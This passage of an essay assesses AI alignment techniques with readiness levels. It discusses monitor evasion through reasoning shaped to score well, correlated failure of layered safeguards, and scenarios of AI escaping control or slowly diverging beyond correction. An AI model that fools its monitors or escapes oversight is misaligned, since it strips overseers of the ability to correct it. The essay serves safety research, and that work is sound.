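Smaller changes can also undo a safeguard. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, found that further training after the first stage and distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, may both systematically weaken safety alignment. A company that tests a large model and then sells a smaller copy would therefore have to test the copy as well.

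There is some evidence on the other side. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let automated graders score the written reasoning of some models during training. That could have made the reasoning less useful to monitors, because a model may learn to write what scores well. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage, and *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed. This safeguard seems to have survived the mistake, as far as OpenAI and Redwood could measure.

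The trend may be worse over a longer period. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities increase. If that continues, a monitor's grade will fall with each model generation even if nobody changes the monitor.

If assessors applied NASA's rule for proven units in a new configuration, a technique would go back to TRL 5 or lower with each new model. The objection that grades don't carry over between models therefore applies only to careless use of the scale. But a company that produces a new model every month would have to start raising the technique's level again before it had finished doing so for the previous model.

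Companies could ease this by grading the training method as well as the model it produces. A method that has brought five successive models to TRL 7 deserves more confidence on the sixth than a method that has done so once. The method's record would include GPT-6.1 as a failure, which is more informative than a single TRL that drops to 5 and rises again.

### Techniques that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one technique. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes four layers of protection, including alignment, monitoring and isolation, which are arranged so that the others can limit the harm if one fails. In its 2025 post, Anthropic supported using many audits in parallel, reasoning that nobody is likely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed.

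Layered checks add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action once in a thousand times. Now suppose that none of the three can detect a particular 5 percent of harmful actions. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, but all three together now miss about 5 percent, fifty times as much as before. Grading each check separately would not show this difference.

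AI safeguards can share a weakness in several ways. They may all depend on the model's written reasoning, or one model may be checking another that had the same training. Companies also use models to generate training data and grade other models, so one misaligned model could introduce the same fault into several safeguards. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a company should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so that it can remove the effects.

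Readiness levels have the same gap for weapons, since a weapon can fail even when each of its parts works. Grading the combined layers as well as each layer would help. An assessor could switch off one layer at a time and see what the others catch, or look for actions that get past all of them. The second test takes a lot of work, because such actions are rare if the layers are effective.

Anthropic acknowledged that its approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. A readiness grade for a set of audits would have to reflect that. Ten audits that find nothing are more reassuring the more they differ from one another, and those differences are harder to grade than the number of audits.

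### A technique with no safe trial

NASA couldn't test the James Webb telescope in real conditions without launching it, but a failure would have meant losing only the telescope. Alignment researchers worry most about an AI system that people can't correct or shut down. The first full operational test of a technique meant to prevent that is also the first time the technique has to work, and the developers may not get a second try if it fails.

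The textbook warns against relying on gradual improvement because there may be a level of capability above which a system suddenly becomes unmanageable, so that experience below it is misleading. A long record at TRL 9 could also mislead. Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on Martin's post, imagined techniques that pass every test until well past human-level AI. In his scenario, the systems' behavior slowly diverges from what people want around 2100, but by then the economy depends on them and nobody can undo the change.

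Martin replied that he didn't think this scenario was among the hard ones, because people would have time to notice the problem and would have very capable, mostly obedient AI to help them foresee it. His answer is plausible if the divergence is slow and visible, but in Bagiński's scenario it becomes visible too late. A readiness grade can't show who is right, because both expect the same record until the divergence becomes visible.

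A practical reply is to increase AI capabilities in smaller steps. In late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as confidence in alignment and security techniques grows. According to InfoCom's summary, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Under such limits, a technique would have a record of real use on the previous generation, which would be only slightly weaker than the system it has to control.

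That still leaves some risk at every step, and if the textbook is right about sudden thresholds, one of the steps could be much larger than it looks. But it's better than going straight from a laboratory result to a system far beyond human ability. A grader could also state the gap explicitly, for example "TRL 9 on current models, TRL 3 on models that outperform their overseers".

### Methods that are easy to demonstrate

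A funding system that rewards high grades will favor methods that move up the scale quickly. A monitor can prove useful within a month by catching problems. A theory of how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable could stay at TRL 1 for ten years and still matter most. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes empirical alignment research from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. Graders can't agree that a conceptual result has reached TRL 2 if they disagree about whether it is correct.

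Ease of adoption also affects which techniques advance first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports success with adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns, which needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. The paper notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely reduces performance. Such techniques will therefore reach TRL 7 and above first, because those levels require a company to use them.

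Developers do adopt computationally demanding methods when the danger is obvious. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI accepted this increase after the Hugging Face incident, while its largest planned training run was on hold.

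At NASA, science budgets covered the lowest readiness levels, so fundamental ideas didn't have to compete with nearly finished devices for funding. An alignment funder could protect slow research in the same way, by reserving a share of its money for the lowest levels and judging that share by other standards. The grades would then be useful for showing when a plan for controlling very capable systems depends on something still at TRL 1. Joseph Bloom's remark about Martin's scale applies here too, since a good tool for communication may be a poor tool for deciding what is true.

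### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes a gate that doesn't use readiness levels. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a document that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to argue that a system is acceptably safe. In 2024 Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, under which a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

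A safety case is an argument about a whole system and has to address the layers together, while a readiness grade could support one line of that argument. If the argument relies on a monitor, a reader could see from the grade that the monitor has reached TRL 6 on this model but has not yet been tried in real work. A technique that is essential to the argument would be the equivalent of a critical technology in a weapon program.

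OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more sharply. It argues that their appeal comes from the record of safety cases in dangerous industries, so if AI developers adopt none of those industries' methods, the appeal is unfounded and they should call the documents something else. A formal readiness assessment, with outside experts and evidence they can check, is one method developers could adopt.

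IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that under the guidelines several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Giving several people a veto protects better against one person's enthusiasm than the Pentagon's single decision maker does, but all of these people work for the company that wants the model.

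The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The stages correspond closely to the relevant environment, a supervised operational trial, and general use. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, so a weak technique can pass if the others compensate for it.

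Altman and Brockman propose gates at levels of capability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a threshold, and OpenAI suggests that the criteria for the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model. This is the closest anyone has come to a Milestone B for alignment, with monitoring as the critical technology. The proposal doesn't define how much proof is enough, which a readiness level could do, and it lacks a reliable way to tell when a model has reached the gate.

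OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set shared definitions for the levels and test environments before companies start claiming to have reached those levels.
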